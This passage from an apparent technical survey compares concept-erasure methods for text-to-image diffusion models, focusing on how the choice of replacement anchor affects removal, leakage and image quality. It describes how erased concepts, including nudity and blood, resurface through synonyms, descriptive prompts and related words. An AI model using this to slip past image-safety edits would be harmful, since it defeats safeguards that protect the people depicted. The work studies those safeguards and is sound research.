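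The strongest correlation, −0.69, is between dispersion and the average fall in the response for celebrities. However, the size of the fall depends on the starting response. If the original model draws a celebrity badly, recognition can't fall much, and the tracing for that person may also be noisy. The residual, which corrects for the starting value, correlates much more weakly with dispersion.

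Zhang and colleagues describe these measures as sensitivity to the anchor, but the residual is an average over anchors. A concept that kept 80 percent of its response with every anchor would count as highly sensitive even though the anchor made no difference. The gap between the best and worst anchors would measure sensitivity directly. The correlations are better evidence that concepts spread over many layers are harder to erase in general.

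### The anchor or the editing method?

The same replacement can succeed with one method and fail with another. When Bui and colleagues fine-tuned a model to treat "English springer" as an empty prompt, the breed disappeared completely. When Zhang and colleagues used an empty prompt with SPEED, cats remained in 85 percent of images and dogs in 97.5 percent.

This is probably because output matching works on the whole prompt. If any word in it still leads the model to draw a springer, training continues to correct the prediction. SPEED changes only how the model treats particular embeddings, and the prompt's other embeddings also carry information about the cat, as in Lu and colleagues' puppy example.

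An empty prompt doesn't compete with this leftover information, and neither does "ground", since a cat can sit on the ground. "Dog" does, because it prompts the model to draw a different animal in the same place. This would explain why a sibling anchor removed every cat when the empty prompt and "ground" both failed, but not why the empty prompt left pigs in only 1.5 percent of images.

The anchor matters much less in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, and the method's formula suggests why. Let g be the direction of the erased concept after the original matrix has acted on it, and let R be the matrix that picks out the part of a direction shared with the anchor. The method looks for a rotation P that makes

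gᵀ(I − R)Pg

as small as possible while keeping other concepts in place. (I − R)g is the part of the erased concept that the anchor lacks, and the rotation turns the concept away from that part. This resembles the push in ESD more than a redirection. The anchor only determines which features the push spares, so a poor choice does less harm.

The same paper compares several methods on the same five classes. The classifier still recognized the erased class in 21.8 percent of images with SPEED, 16.2 percent with ESD, 14.0 percent with UCE and 8.3 percent with MACE. These four methods differ by up to 13.5 points, while the anchors tested in the paper's own method differ by up to about 3. The results also depend on each method's settings. Concept Ablation left the erased class in 97.7 percent of images, but Zhao and colleagues measured 16.8 percent for objects with the same method. SPEED left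 cats in only 0.4 percent of images in this comparison, so its failure with the empty prompt is not typical of the method.

The choice of anchor made a large difference for nudity. Zhang and colleagues erased nudity with different anchors, then counted exposed body parts in images generated from the I2P prompts. The table leaves out armpits, bellies and feet. Their sibling anchors were gardeners, one of them in overalls and long sleeves, and such clothing would lower the armpit count even if the erasure were no more thorough.

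| Anchor | SPEED | MACE |
|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 136 | not reported |
| "A person wearing clothes" | 42 | 32 |
| Gardeners | 9 | 11 |

The unedited model had 336 detections. With the same anchor, SPEED and MACE gave similar results, so the anchor mattered more here than the choice between them. The more specific anchor also changed ordinary images more than "a person wearing clothes" did, raising the FID from 25.8 to 31.6 with SPEED and from 9.2 to 14.3 with MACE. By contrast, the wording of the safe prompts made little difference in Farashah and colleagues' method.

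### Other names for the same thing

Most tests of anchors use prompts that name the erased concept. Tests with synonyms are harder to pass, but some are less demanding because the synonyms repeat the concept's name. In the nine-object test, the synonyms for "banana" were "ripe banana", "yellow banana" and "banana fruit". With a sibling anchor, none of these prompts produced a banana. The list for "garbage truck" had different names, such as "trash truck", and 22 percent of the images still showed a garbage truck.

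Xue and colleagues built a more demanding test. For each of 50 concepts, a language model listed 15 expressions that should disappear with it, including synonyms, descriptions and subtypes such as "Chihuahua" for "dog". It also listed 15 similar concepts to keep. Their method, CRCE, applies ESD's training goal to ten of the expressions, with more weight on those the language model rates as closely related, and leaves five for testing. Comparing CRCE with ESD therefore shows the effect of erasing more expressions while keeping the same replacement.

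The table gives the results for objects. A vision-language model judged whether each image showed the named concept.

| Method | Erased concept | Expressions CRCE trained on | New expressions | New concepts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.3% | 87.2% | 91.6% | 80.6% |
| ESD | 3.3% | 37.7% | 39.9% | 69.9% |
| MACE | 2.1% | 12.1% | 9.1% | 68.8% |
| CRCE | 1.3% | 12.8% | 26.3% | 79.6% |

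ESD almost completely removed the erased objects from images when prompts named them, but they still appeared in 40 percent of images for the new expressions. CRCE reduced this to 26 percent without changing the replacement. Its list helped most with the expressions on it, so a short list may not cover every other way of referring to the concept. CRCE also trains the model to preserve similar concepts, which probably explains its better result in the last column. With MACE, which uses generic anchors such as "sky", the erased objects appeared least often for the new expressions, but fewer similar concepts were preserved.

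A stronger edit wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because words for the same thing aren't always close together in CLIP's embedding space. Xue and colleagues found that "dog" is closer to "cat" and "pig" (distances of 0.42 and 0.47) than to "service dog" or "guide dog" (0.53 and 0.54). If an edit spreads according to this distance, it will damage "cat" before it removes "guide dog". Changing the anchor can't fix this, because the anchor affects how far words move more than which ones move.

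### Subtypes and descriptions

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested leakage on a larger scale. It combined each of 79 everyday objects with sizes, colors and materials, as in "small red metallic car", and ran the resulting 5,056 prompts on models edited with six methods, including UCE, MACE and ESD.

Objects erased from images for simple prompts often reappeared when the prompt also described them. Erasing "bird" removed birds from images for "a bird" but not for "a red bird". Across prompts for each erased object and its descriptions, CLIP still recognized the object in 23 to 34 percent of images, depending on the method, compared with 93 percent for the unedited model. These prompts all contain the object's name, so no synonym is needed to bring the object back.

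Erasing a broad category had even less effect on its members. After Saha and colleagues erased "vehicle", prompts for cars, buses and other vehicles still produced a vehicle in 92 to 95 percent of images, almost the same as before. Erasure worked better for kitchen items, where the share fell from 95 percent to between 59 and 66 percent. A developer who wants to remove all vehicles would have to erase the individual kinds as well. Erasing them one at a time may help, since erasing the variants of "couch" one after another removed couches more effectively than erasing all of them at once.

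Saha and colleagues also found that an erased object's attributes, such as its color, can move to another object in the picture. If a user asks for a blue couch and a potted plant after "couch" has been erased, the plant may turn blue. This happened in 35 percent of images from the unedited model and in 52 to 61 percent after erasure. A sibling anchor might reduce it by giving the color another piece of furniture to attach to. The benchmark doesn't vary the anchor, so this remains untested.

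### Suggestive contexts

Training on a bare name may also leave the concept intact in more complex prompts. In *A Concept is More Than a Word*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) train on the erased concept in many contexts and put the anchor in the same context each time. For the actor Henry Cavill, for example, they match "Henry Cavill waving" to "a man waving". The edit should change who is in the picture but not what he is doing.

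If all the prompts use the same sentence, the erasure can become tied to that sentence's wording, but with 20 different contexts, the prompts mainly have the name in common. The table shows how strongly images still resembled the erased person or character, as rated from 0 to 100 by a vision-language model. ACE is another fine-tuning method.

| Method | Ten celebrities: name only | Ten celebrities: with contexts | Mario: name only | Mario: with contexts |
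|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 11.8 | 5.5 | 16.3 | 13.5 |
| Adversarial Preservation | 13.6 | 6.1 | 12.7 | 8.6 |
| AGE | 18.8 | 12.6 | 11.0 | 6.0 |
| ACE | 29.5 | 13.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| UCE | 4.5 | 2.8 | 21.8 | 26.6 |

Adding contexts improved removal in eight of the ten comparisons. The exceptions were Mario with ACE, which had already removed nearly all trace of him, and Mario with UCE. UCE used a different version of the technique, which mixes a little of other embeddings, such as that of "a man", into the name's embedding. Adding contexts also preserved other celebrities much better with ESD and Adversarial Preservation, but slightly worse with ACE and clearly worse with UCE.

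Prompts of moderate complexity, such as one that shows the actor with another person beside a bookshelf, gave the best results. Pham and colleagues suggest that the other details in longer prompts obscure the person's identity, which weakens the training signal.

Varied contexts reduced the resemblance to Mario much less when prompts described him without naming him. With Adversarial Preservation, it fell only from 38.1 to 33.8. This is expected, since every training context included his name. More generally, people can often recover concepts that seem erased.

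Prompts that mention related things can also bring an erased concept back. Zhang and colleagues found that after they erased "blood", prompts with words such as "red", "wound" and "stain" could still produce bloodstains or similar red marks. They used BERT to measure how much more likely the erased word was to fill a blank in sentences about related things than in neutral sentences. Concepts with a larger difference generally reappeared in more images.

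An anchor with fewer of the same associations may reduce this, so SELECT filters out candidates that share too many. But a model can learn what a wound looks like from pictures whose captions never mention blood. Redirecting "blood" to "sap" changes the meaning of "wound" only as far as "wound" overlaps with "blood". To keep blood out of pictures of wounds, the developer would have to change "wound" as well, after deciding whether the model should still be able to draw wounds.

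## What should a prompt for an erased concept produce?

A text-to-image model still produces an image when a prompt names an erased concept, however thorough the erasure. Some papers on erasure evaluate whether that image is usable and keeps the rest of the request, while others evaluate only whether the concept is absent. A developer might also prefer an obviously failed image, so that users know something was withheld.

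### Three possible aims

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Six-CD*, argue that the model should still produce a usable picture. Their example is a prompt for Iron Man watching fireworks by a lake at night. After SDD redirected Iron Man to an empty prompt, the fireworks disappeared too. The researchers consider such a picture meaningless to the user, and think this matters most for people who mention an unwanted concept by accident or don't know that anyone objects to it.

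Other work on safe image generation has the same aim. *PromptSafe* (2025) calls for pictures that are both safe and meaningful, and criticizes UCE for artifacts and blurred textures. *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes a way to get usable pictures without editing the image generator. A second model looks at the prompt and the picture and rewrites the prompt only if the picture is unsafe. It is instructed to keep as much of the user's creative intent as possible.

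Users sometimes request an erased concept by accident. Wójcik and colleagues erased nudity with UnHype and then tried prompts such as "a nude color lipstick on a marble countertop" and "a naked mole rat in a burrow". Some of the pictures changed, although nobody had asked for a naked person. So did a medical anatomy illustration, whose prompt contained neither "nude" nor "naked". A well-formed picture of a clothed person would not help these users.

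The second aim, a picture that lacks the concept, makes sense when the request is deliberately harmful, because there is no need to give that user a good picture. Many tests also measure only whether the concept is absent and other concepts are intact. In their main object test, Wójcik and colleagues redirected "a bird" to "a ground". A classifier still recognized a bird in 8.5 percent of images and recognized the other classes in 98.6 percent. Those scores would be the same whether the bird prompt produced bare earth or a squirrel on a branch.

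The argument for a visible failure is that a convincing substitute hides the edit. Someone who asks for a particular politician and gets a plausible stranger may not notice the substitution. Stable Diffusion's optional filter avoids this problem by removing unwanted pictures after generation. An edited model has no separate way to notify users of the edit, and a broken picture does so poorly because it looks like a malfunction.

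A developer could train the model to draw a plain placeholder card for erased prompts. Heng and Soh came close to this when they made a small model draw random pixels in place of a digit. But a placeholder would be an anchor unrelated to the erased concept, which is likely to do more damage to other concepts. An online service can more easily show a written notice, or the rewritten prompt, next to the picture.

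The best output probably depends on the concept. Most of a typical prompt for an erased cartoon character is harmless and worth following. But if the whole prompt describes sexual violence, little is left to follow, and a notice seems more useful than a pleasant substitute image.

### Parent category or empty prompt

Wójcik and colleagues tested how the anchor affects these pictures using UnHype, in which a small network takes a prompt's CLIP embedding and generates temporary changes to the image model's weights. Those changes should be close to zero for harmless prompts. The researchers erased all ten Imagenette classes together, once with an empty prompt as the anchor and once with a safe parent category for each class, such as "a sports ball" for "golf ball" and "electronic device" for "cassette player".

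In the sample images, replacing a concept with its parent category gave well-formed pictures of the substitute, while replacing it with the empty prompt gave textures and visual noise. Some neighboring concepts also degraded. After "chain saw" was erased, hand saws and power drills lost their characteristic look. After "golf ball" was erased, golf clubs lost their metal heads and the pictures drifted toward landscapes.

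The table shows how well images matched prompts related to the erased concept, such as "a golf club" when "golf ball" was erased. Higher CLIP scores mean a closer match.

| Erased class | Parent category | Empty prompt |
|---|---|---|
| French horn | 0.247 | 0.210 |
| Cassette player | 0.227 | 0.203 |
| Chain saw | 0.242 | 0.220 |
| Golf ball | 0.254 | 0.236 |
| Church | 0.236 | 0.232 |
| Parachute | 0.248 | 0.245 |
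| Average of all ten classes | 0.246 | 0.230 |

The empty prompt did worse for all ten classes, though the difference was tiny for some. The comparison has no score for the unedited model, so it doesn't show how much damage the parent categories did. The scores also cover only the neighbors, while the evidence about the erased prompts comes from sample images.

The empty prompt may not be the only cause of the noise. UnHype also pushes the model away from the erased concept, and the same setting pushes harder when the anchor is farther from that concept, as the empty prompt may be. An unedited Stable Diffusion model draws plausible pictures from an empty prompt, so imitating that response shouldn't produce noise by itself. Repeating the test without the push would show whether the empty prompt or the push causes the noise.

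The most useful substitute for an erased concept can also suppress related concepts. In a test on visually similar classes, Wójcik and colleagues erased two kinds of cat, tabby and tiger cat. Someone who asks for a tabby would probably accept another cat, but redirecting to "cat" suppressed all the breeds, so they used "animal" instead. Persian and Siamese cats then survived, but the share of recognizable Egyptian cats still fell from 95.0 to 46.5 percent.

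### A gardener in place of a naked person

When Zhang and colleagues erased nudity, they wanted to leave the activity and scene in a prompt unchanged, and they considered "a person wearing clothes" too vague to cancel out nudity. They replaced "nudity" with "a gardener in overalls and long sleeves" and "sexual" with "a gardener planting flowers in a public park".

The table gives NudeNet's full counts for the I2P prompts, this time including armpits, bellies and feet. The other two columns are for images generated from 30,000 ordinary MS-COCO captions.

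| Method and anchor | Detections | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 647 | – | 31.3 |
| SPEED, empty prompt | 265 | 40.9 | 27.0 |
| SPEED, clothed person | 75 | 25.8 | 30.3 |
| SPEED, gardeners | 15 | 31.6 | 28.3 |
| MACE, clothed person | 80 | 9.2 | 29.7 |
| MACE, gardeners | 33 | 14.3 | 29.1 |

The unedited model has no FID score, so the gardeners' higher FID probably reflects greater drift from that model's pictures. Drift alone doesn't make a picture worse, but with SPEED the CLIP score also fell by two points, so the pictures followed their captions less well. The empty prompt did worst on all three measures.

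These figures don't show what image a user gets after asking for a nude. The prompt "a nude bather in a lake" could produce a gardener in a lake, a gardener in a garden, or something less coherent. Zhang and colleagues' other candidates for replacing "nudity" include a beekeeper in a protective suit, a firefighter in full gear and a scuba diver in a wetsuit. Their clothing covers the body, so images of them should score well with NudeNet whether or not they suit the scene. The semantic coherence score is meant to catch such mismatches, but it is based only on the wording. Farashah and colleagues' safe prompts, by contrast, keep each scene and change the clothes.

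Removing harmless content can also improve a model's score on a nudity detector. For Flux, Wójcik and colleagues redirected "feet" to "shoes or fully covered footwear" and "belly" to "midsection covered by clothing". The detector, NudeNet, counts exposed feet and bellies, and total detections fell from 605 to 32. A user who asks for bare feet on a beach may now get shoes, which would lower the count.

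### How the usual measures reward broken pictures

FID and CLIP scores on ordinary captions show whether the rest of the model still works. Because none of those captions includes the erased concept, the scores can't show whether a prompt for it produces a clothed person or colored noise.

Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, say that FID can't measure the quality of pictures generated from prompts for an erased concept. If the reference set is the original model's pictures of the concept, even perfect replacements should look different from it, so a high FID could mean either good substitutes or ruined pictures.

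Zhao and colleagues nevertheless count a higher FID on erased prompts as better erasure. Across nine artists' styles, AdvAnchor with the whole-prediction loss had the highest average FID, at 417, compared with 310 for ESD, 274 for SDD and 241 for Concept Ablation. But television static would probably score higher than competent paintings in another style, because it is less like the original paintings. AdvAnchor looks for an anchor that degrades the model's pictures of the erased concept, so a high FID is expected, but it doesn't show whether those pictures are broken.

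FID and a classifier can rank erasure methods differently, as they did for Van Gogh's style. AdvAnchor's FID was 405 and SDD's was 255, which suggests that AdvAnchor removed the style more thoroughly. But the classifier recognized Van Gogh far more often after AdvAnchor than after SDD.

An erasure method can also achieve a low recognition rate by damaging the model. In Wójcik and colleagues' comparison of ten-class erasures, the version of ESD that changes layers outside cross-attention left no recognizable images of any erased class, but it did so because the model had lost much of its ability to draw anything. Its CLIP score on ordinary captions was only 22.5, compared with 30.6 for UnHype.

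CLIP scores on erased prompts have the same weakness, since a good substitute and a distorted picture both match the concept's name poorly. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this for artists' styles and recommend inspecting the pictures for distortion. But their combined score for styles is the CLIP score for retained styles minus the score for erased ones, so distorted pictures of an erased style would raise it.

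### Scoring the rest of the request

Two benchmarks measure whether the picture still shows the harmless part of a prompt. Ren and colleagues write each prompt in two versions, such as "{celebrity} is dancing in the rain" and "dancing in the rain". They generate a picture from the first version and use CLIP to compare it with the second. Human ratings agreed closely with this score.

Ren and colleagues tested ten removal methods. All did worse on the harmless part of prompts that named an erased concept than on entirely harmless prompts. The result held when they compared these prompts with harmless versions of the same prompts. MACE's performance dropped the most, and they suspect this is because its training concentrates on the area of the picture that contains the erased concept and neglects the rest. They left out this step for artists' styles, which have no such area, and MACE did well.

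In a more specific test by Moon and colleagues, a language model lists the physical things in a prompt other than the erased concept, and a vision-language model checks whether each one appears in the picture. The table shows their results for celebrities. Every edited model removed most of the likenesses, so incomplete erasure affects this comparison less than it would for other categories.

| Method | Images that show the erased celebrity | Other requested things present |
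|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 62.8% | 55.5% |
| Concept Ablation | 2.2% | 58.7% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 57.6% |
| MACE | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| ESD | 8.5% | 53.9% |
| Selective Amnesia | 0.2% | 48.2% |

Concept Ablation, which usually redirects to a broader category, kept slightly more of the request than the unedited model did. Moon and colleagues suggest that leaving out the celebrity makes the other things in the picture easier to draw, because there are fewer to combine. Selective Amnesia also uses a named replacement but came last in this table. Even with a sensible replacement, the picture may be unusable if the training damages the model in other ways.

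Moon and colleagues left nudity and violence out of this test because such concepts tend to affect the whole prompt. That omits some of the cases where the choice of replacement is hardest. Their other measure of erased prompts does cover nudity and violence. It is a predicted rating of how attractive each picture is, so a pretty landscape can score well even if the user asked for something else. The average ratings were also close together, from 5.10 to 5.34 for the edited models and 5.34 for the original.

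### When the replacement is a real person

A well-formed picture that matches the rest of the prompt can still be a bad result, for example if it shows another real person. Zhang and colleagues replace celebrities with other celebrities, and they instruct the language model not to use general terms such as "a person". The resulting anchors include Kamala Harris, Greta Thunberg, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and Sundar Pichai, and the actor Lupita Nyong'o appears 15 times.

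Replacing an erased celebrity with another could transfer the harm from one person to the other. Ren and colleagues give fake pictures of celebrities in jail as an example of misuse. After the replacement, a prompt that would have shown the first celebrity in jail may show the second there, although the user never typed the second name. The instructions exclude people on the erasure list as replacements, but that protects only those the developer has already decided to remove.

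The usual face-recognition test doesn't detect this problem, because a clear likeness of someone else counts as a success.

Generic anchors avoid naming anyone, and they can work well. Wójcik and colleagues redirected 100 celebrities to "a man" or "a woman", and the program identified the erased person in only 0.46 percent of images. But when Zhang and colleagues used SPEED, redirecting to named celebrities removed likenesses more thoroughly than redirecting to "a person". A developer who uses SPEED may therefore have to choose between a more complete erasure and a replacement that doesn't involve another real person. Blending three people, as Seo and colleagues did, could be a compromise if the resulting face doesn't resemble any of them.

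Erasing an artist's style raises a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues mostly replace these styles with movements, such as cubism or ukiyo-e, or with descriptions such as "documentary fine-art portrait photography style". This avoids naming another artist, although a model learns any movement from the work of individual artists.

Other ways of choosing an anchor are more likely to produce a named artist. Zhao and colleagues use the template "A picture of a …'s painting" for hand-picked anchors, and an artist's name fits naturally in the blank. Their test styles include those of Kelly McKernan and another contemporary illustrator, Tyler Edlin. If a developer redirected McKernan's style to Edlin's, the model would respond to requests for McKernan's style by imitating Edlin, which would be a poor way to settle a complaint about imitation.

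### What a test of plausibility would need

A useful test would first state what the picture is for. If the aim is a usable picture, the prompts should describe plenty of things besides the erased concept, as in both benchmarks. They should also include innocent uses of the same words, such as "nude lipstick". For nudity, people could write the harmless version of each prompt by hand, as Ren and colleagues did for their general categories.

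Raters would then judge separately whether each picture shows the erased concept, whether it is obviously distorted, and which of the other requested things it shows. They should also check for a recognizable real person or a living artist's style that the prompt didn't name. Combining the answers into one score would let thorough removal make up for a distorted picture. An average could also hide a small share of distorted pictures, so the results should include that share.

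The test also needs fair reference pictures from the original model. Its pictures for the harmless version of each prompt would show how well it can draw the rest of the request. Comparing the erased model's pictures with the original model's pictures for the anchor would show whether the redirection worked. FID would suit this second comparison, where a lower score means that the erased prompt now produces pictures more like the anchor's.

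To isolate the anchor's effect, researchers would also keep fixed the editing method and the push away from the erased concept, and compare anchors at equal removal rates.

A visible failure needs a different test. Researchers could show people the prompt and the picture and ask whether the model had followed the request, made a mistake or withheld something. A placeholder would pass if most people said the model had withheld something, so a convincing substitute would probably fail even if it scored well on every other measure.

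## How should replacements be assigned when many concepts are erased?

A developer who erases 100 celebrities can redirect them all to one anchor, such as "a person", or find a separate anchor for each. Sharing an anchor is common because it takes almost no work. Chatthee and colleagues use "person" for every celebrity, and *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* uses "celebrity". SELECT and AGE instead give each erased concept its own anchor.

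Erasing many concepts is hard whichever anchors the developer picks. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* tested several methods at their default settings by erasing 10 and then 100 celebrities. The table shows the percentage of images in which a face-recognition program identified the named person.

| Method | Erased people (10 erased) | Retained people (10 erased) | Erased people (100 erased) | Retained people (100 erased) |
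|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Ablation | 25.5 | 87.3 | 0.8 | 11.1 |
| ESD | 9.8 | 34.9 | 18.8 | 24.2 |
| UCE | 2.5 | 90.9 | 58.7 | 76.8 |
| MACE | 1.9 | 96.7 | 8.0 | 91.6 |
| SPEED | 3.2 | 96.5 | 5.2 | 92.7 |
| The paper's own method | 0.6 | 96.9 | 3.4 | 94.4 |

With 100 names to erase, UCE no longer removed most of them, while Concept Ablation removed them but ruined images of nearly everyone else. MACE, SPEED and the paper's own method lost only a few points.

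### Similar concepts with different anchors

The closed-form edit shows what separate anchors demand of a model. Suppose an edit sends two erased names, c₁ and c₂, exactly to the anchors a₁ and a₂. Subtracting one requirement from the other gives

W′(c₁ − c₂) = W(a₁ − a₂)

The edited matrix has to map the difference between the two names to the difference between their anchors. If the names' embeddings are 0.2 apart and the anchors' are 1.0 apart, the matrix must stretch that difference about fivefold, assuming for simplicity that W preserves lengths. It also stretches differences between other names that lie in the same direction, unless the retain set protects those names.

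When two names share an anchor, the right-hand side is zero, so the matrix flattens the difference between the names instead of stretching it. Erasing 100 names with one anchor flattens up to 99 directions, and a retained actor whose embedding relies on some of them may start to look like a generic person.

The formula therefore doesn't determine which choice does less damage, but it suggests giving similar concepts similar anchors, perhaps with one anchor for each group of related concepts. Wójcik and colleagues did something like this when they redirected celebrities to "a man" or "a woman".

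### When anchors conflict

Anchors chosen separately can also conflict. In their nine-object test, Zhang and colleagues redirected "cat" to "dog" and "dog" to "cat". This caused no trouble because they erased each concept from its own copy of the model. A single edit that did both would make "cat" produce dogs and "dog" produce cats, so the model would still draw both animals.

If "cat" and "dog" are each assigned the other as a replacement, erasing them one after the other doesn't remove both concepts. Once "cat" has been redirected to "dog", both words produce dogs. If the next edit redirects "dog" to what "cat" produces in the current model, nothing changes, because "cat" already produces dogs. If it uses what "cat" produced in the original model, "dog" starts to produce cats.

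Anchors can also form longer chains. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* redirects "frog" to "bird", "bird" to "cat" and "cat" to "dog" in its tests on ten everyday classes. All of its ten anchors except "sky" are also among those classes. This paper also erased each class separately, but the same list would be a poor choice for erasing all ten at once.

Retain sets can cause a similar problem. Chris Evans and Chris Hemsworth are both among the 100 celebrities to be erased, but a language model asked for people similar to Evans might list Hemsworth as someone to retain. UCE's objective would then include both changing Hemsworth's representation and preserving it, so the result would be a compromise. SPEED's hard constraint would leave his representation unchanged, so the model could still generate him.

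A developer can avoid the obvious conflicts by checking every anchor and retained concept against the erasure list. SELECT does this for anchors. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, whose example of a good replacement is "dog" to "cat", instead give their language model only one concept at a time, so it can't avoid choosing another concept on the list.

Comparing names doesn't catch every anchor that is too close to an erased concept. SELECT's anchors for artists' styles include Impressionism, although Claude Monet and Camille Pissarro are on the erasure list. If an erased artist is redirected to Impressionism, the resulting images could therefore look like Monet's. One of the celebrity anchors, "Melania Gulić", shares a distinctive first name with Melania Trump, who is also on the list.

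### One hundred celebrities

Zhang and colleagues compared the shared anchor "a person" with SELECT's separate anchors on 100 erased and 100 retained celebrities, with 25 images of each. They dropped SELECT's neighbor retain sets because some of the neighbors were on the erasure list. Every edit used the same 100 retained names, so the retain set can't explain the differences in results.

The table gives the percentage of images in which the face-recognition program identified the named person. The combined score is the harmonic mean of removal and retention, based on the program's top guess.

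| Method and anchor | Erased people, top guess | Erased people, top five guesses | Retained people, top guess | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 94.0 | 95.4 | 92.6 | – |
| SPEED, "a person" | 24.2 | 38.4 | 89.3 | 82.0 |
| SPEED, separate anchors | 12.7 | 27.0 | 88.7 | 88.0 |
| MACE, "a person" | 2.5 | 6.3 | 79.0 | 87.3 |
| MACE, separate anchors | 1.6 | 4.6 | 76.9 | 86.3 |

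With SPEED, separate anchors nearly halved recognition of the erased people and hardly affected the others. Some likeness remained, as the erased person was still among the program's top five guesses in 27 percent of images. With MACE, separate anchors improved removal by 0.9 points but lowered retention by 2.1 points, so the combined score fell. MACE had already removed nearly everyone with "a person", so there was little room for improvement.

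The comparison also changes two things at once, since "a person" is shared and generic while SELECT's anchors are separate and specific. Redirecting all 100 celebrities to one named actor would show which difference matters, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test this.

SELECT also assigns some anchors to more than one celebrity, using only 66 different anchors for the 100 it erases. Six of these anchors, including Keanu Reeves and Robert De Niro, are also on the retain list. They can serve as both because a retained anchor stays as it was.

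The editing method's settings may matter more than the anchors. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* reported erased people in 5.2 percent of SPEED's images, while Zhang and colleagues reported 24.2 percent with "a person" as the anchor, even though both used the same 200 names and five prompt templates. This 19-point gap is larger than the 11.5 points that SELECT gained by changing the anchors. The two papers also reported different retention for MACE, 91.6 percent in one and 79.0 percent in the other.

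The paper's own method also worked well with shared anchors, and it removed the celebrities about equally well with each anchor tested. Retention was 94.5 percent with "person" and 94.7 percent with "car", but 91.6 percent with an empty prompt. The paper didn't test separate anchors for celebrities.

### One hundred artists' styles

Zhang and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on artists' styles, with "art" as the shared anchor. The table gives CLIP scores, which measure how well images matched the named style.

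| Method and anchor | Erased styles (lower is better) | Retained styles (higher is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 29.7 | 29.0 | – |
| SPEED, "art" | 26.9 | 28.6 | 1.7 |
| SPEED, separate anchors | 25.7 | 27.8 | 2.1 |
| MACE, "art" | 22.5 | 28.2 | 5.7 |
| MACE, separate anchors | 21.8 | 28.1 | 6.2 |

With both methods, separate anchors removed slightly more of the erased styles but also slightly weakened the retained ones. Switching to separate anchors lowered the score for erased styles by about 1 point, while switching from SPEED to MACE lowered it by about 4. Separate anchors also changed images for ordinary captions more, raising their FID from 13.6 to 15.1 with SPEED and from 9.9 to 13.5 with MACE. In the celebrity test, they lowered this FID with both methods.

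The retained styles may have been fairly easy to preserve. Their artists' names all begin with A, and the erased artists' names all begin with B or C, so the two groups share no first names. The celebrity test is harder in this respect because it erases Jennifer Aniston, Jennifer Lawrence and Jennifer Lopez but retains Jennifer Connelly, and an edit to "Jennifer" could affect all four.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that SELECT chooses each anchor independently. They think this may explain some of the drop in retention, and leave joint assignment to future work.

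### Twenty-five learned anchors

Bui and colleagues compared AGE with ESD and UCE on erasing all 25 NetFive concepts at once, and tested preservation on the 25 similar concepts and 50 unrelated ones. The table gives success rates based on the classifier's top five predictions.

| Method | Erasing success (ESR-5) | Preserving success (PSR-5) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.3 | 96.8 |
| UCE | 100 | 0.1 |
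| ESD | 78.3 | 72.1 |
| AGE, common English words | 80.2 | 73.9 |
| AGE, handmade list | 68.6 | 91.8 |
| AGE, ImageNet class names | 65.6 | 91.8 |

UCE's perfect erasing score is meaningless because the edited model could generate almost nothing. With common English words as its vocabulary, AGE scored only about two points better than ESD on each measure. With the other two vocabularies, it preserved far more but left the erased concept recognizable in about a third of images.

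Removal was much weaker than in the five-concept test, where AGE scored 95.7 percent. Conflicting anchors may be one reason, since ImageNet's class names include the erased concepts. If AGE redirects "English springer" to "Clumber spaniel", its preserving term helps keep a breed that AGE is also meant to erase. Removing the erased concepts from the vocabulary would prevent this conflict.

The results for dogs fit this explanation. The classifier still recognized the erased breeds in 35.8 percent of images with ImageNet's names, compared with 7.6 percent with the handmade list. But for buildings, such as churches and monasteries, the handmade list did worse, at 74.8 percent compared with 61.2 percent with ImageNet's names. If AGE chose a broad word such as "building", the overlap between that word and the specific buildings it covers could explain the result.

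Less training per concept is another possible cause. If Bui and colleagues kept their usual 1,000 steps, each of the 25 concepts got about 40, compared with 200 in the five-concept test.

### Treating concepts as a group

*Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* handles the erased concepts as a group instead of pairing each one with an anchor. It represents all the erased concepts as one subspace, which contains every weighted sum of their embeddings, and all the anchors as another. The edit suppresses only the part of the erased subspace that lies outside the anchor subspace.

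In the paper's test of this idea on the 100 celebrities, erased people were recognizable in 7.6 percent of images and retained people in 91.4 percent with one-to-one matching. With the joint approach, the figures were 3.4 and 94.4 percent. This is good evidence for the method but little evidence about conflicts between anchors, because the paper lists the same anchor, "celebrity", for everyone.

Erasing concepts jointly doesn't fix a bad list of anchors. If "cat" and "dog" are both the concepts to erase and the anchors, the two sets span the same subspace. The edit then has nothing outside the anchor subspace to suppress, and both concepts remain. If a developer erased all ten everyday classes with the paper's list, only "automobile" and "frog" would contribute anything to suppress, since the other eight also serve as anchors. The paper also warns that images may fall between the anchors.

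*GrOCE* (Han, Ge and colleagues, 2025) avoids the assignment problem by using no anchors. It edits the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The method builds a graph that links words with similar embeddings, then spreads a score outward from the erased word across up to two links. The eight highest-scoring words form a cluster with the erased word. The method then deletes any word in the prompt that is strongly tied to the cluster, and the model draws what the remaining words describe.

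After Han and colleagues erased Snoopy, images of Mickey, SpongeBob and Pikachu had an FID of exactly 0 relative to the original model's images, because the method doesn't change the output for prompts with no deleted words. The CLIP score for Snoopy was 16.92 whether the method erased him alone or with Mickey and SpongeBob.

This approach depends on finding the right clusters. Without the clustering step, the FID for other concepts rose to 427, which Han and colleagues attribute to over-erasure. Their example cluster for "bear" includes "grizzly" and "panda". Deleting "grizzly" makes the erasure more complete, but a developer may want to keep pandas. Erasing 100 celebrities could add as many as 800 related words to the erasure, and some of those might be names of people the developer wants to keep.

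Han and colleagues tested quality with at most three concepts erased at once. They also erased ten concepts in 1.73 seconds but didn't report the quality of the resulting images. Users who run the model themselves can skip the edit.

### A fair comparison

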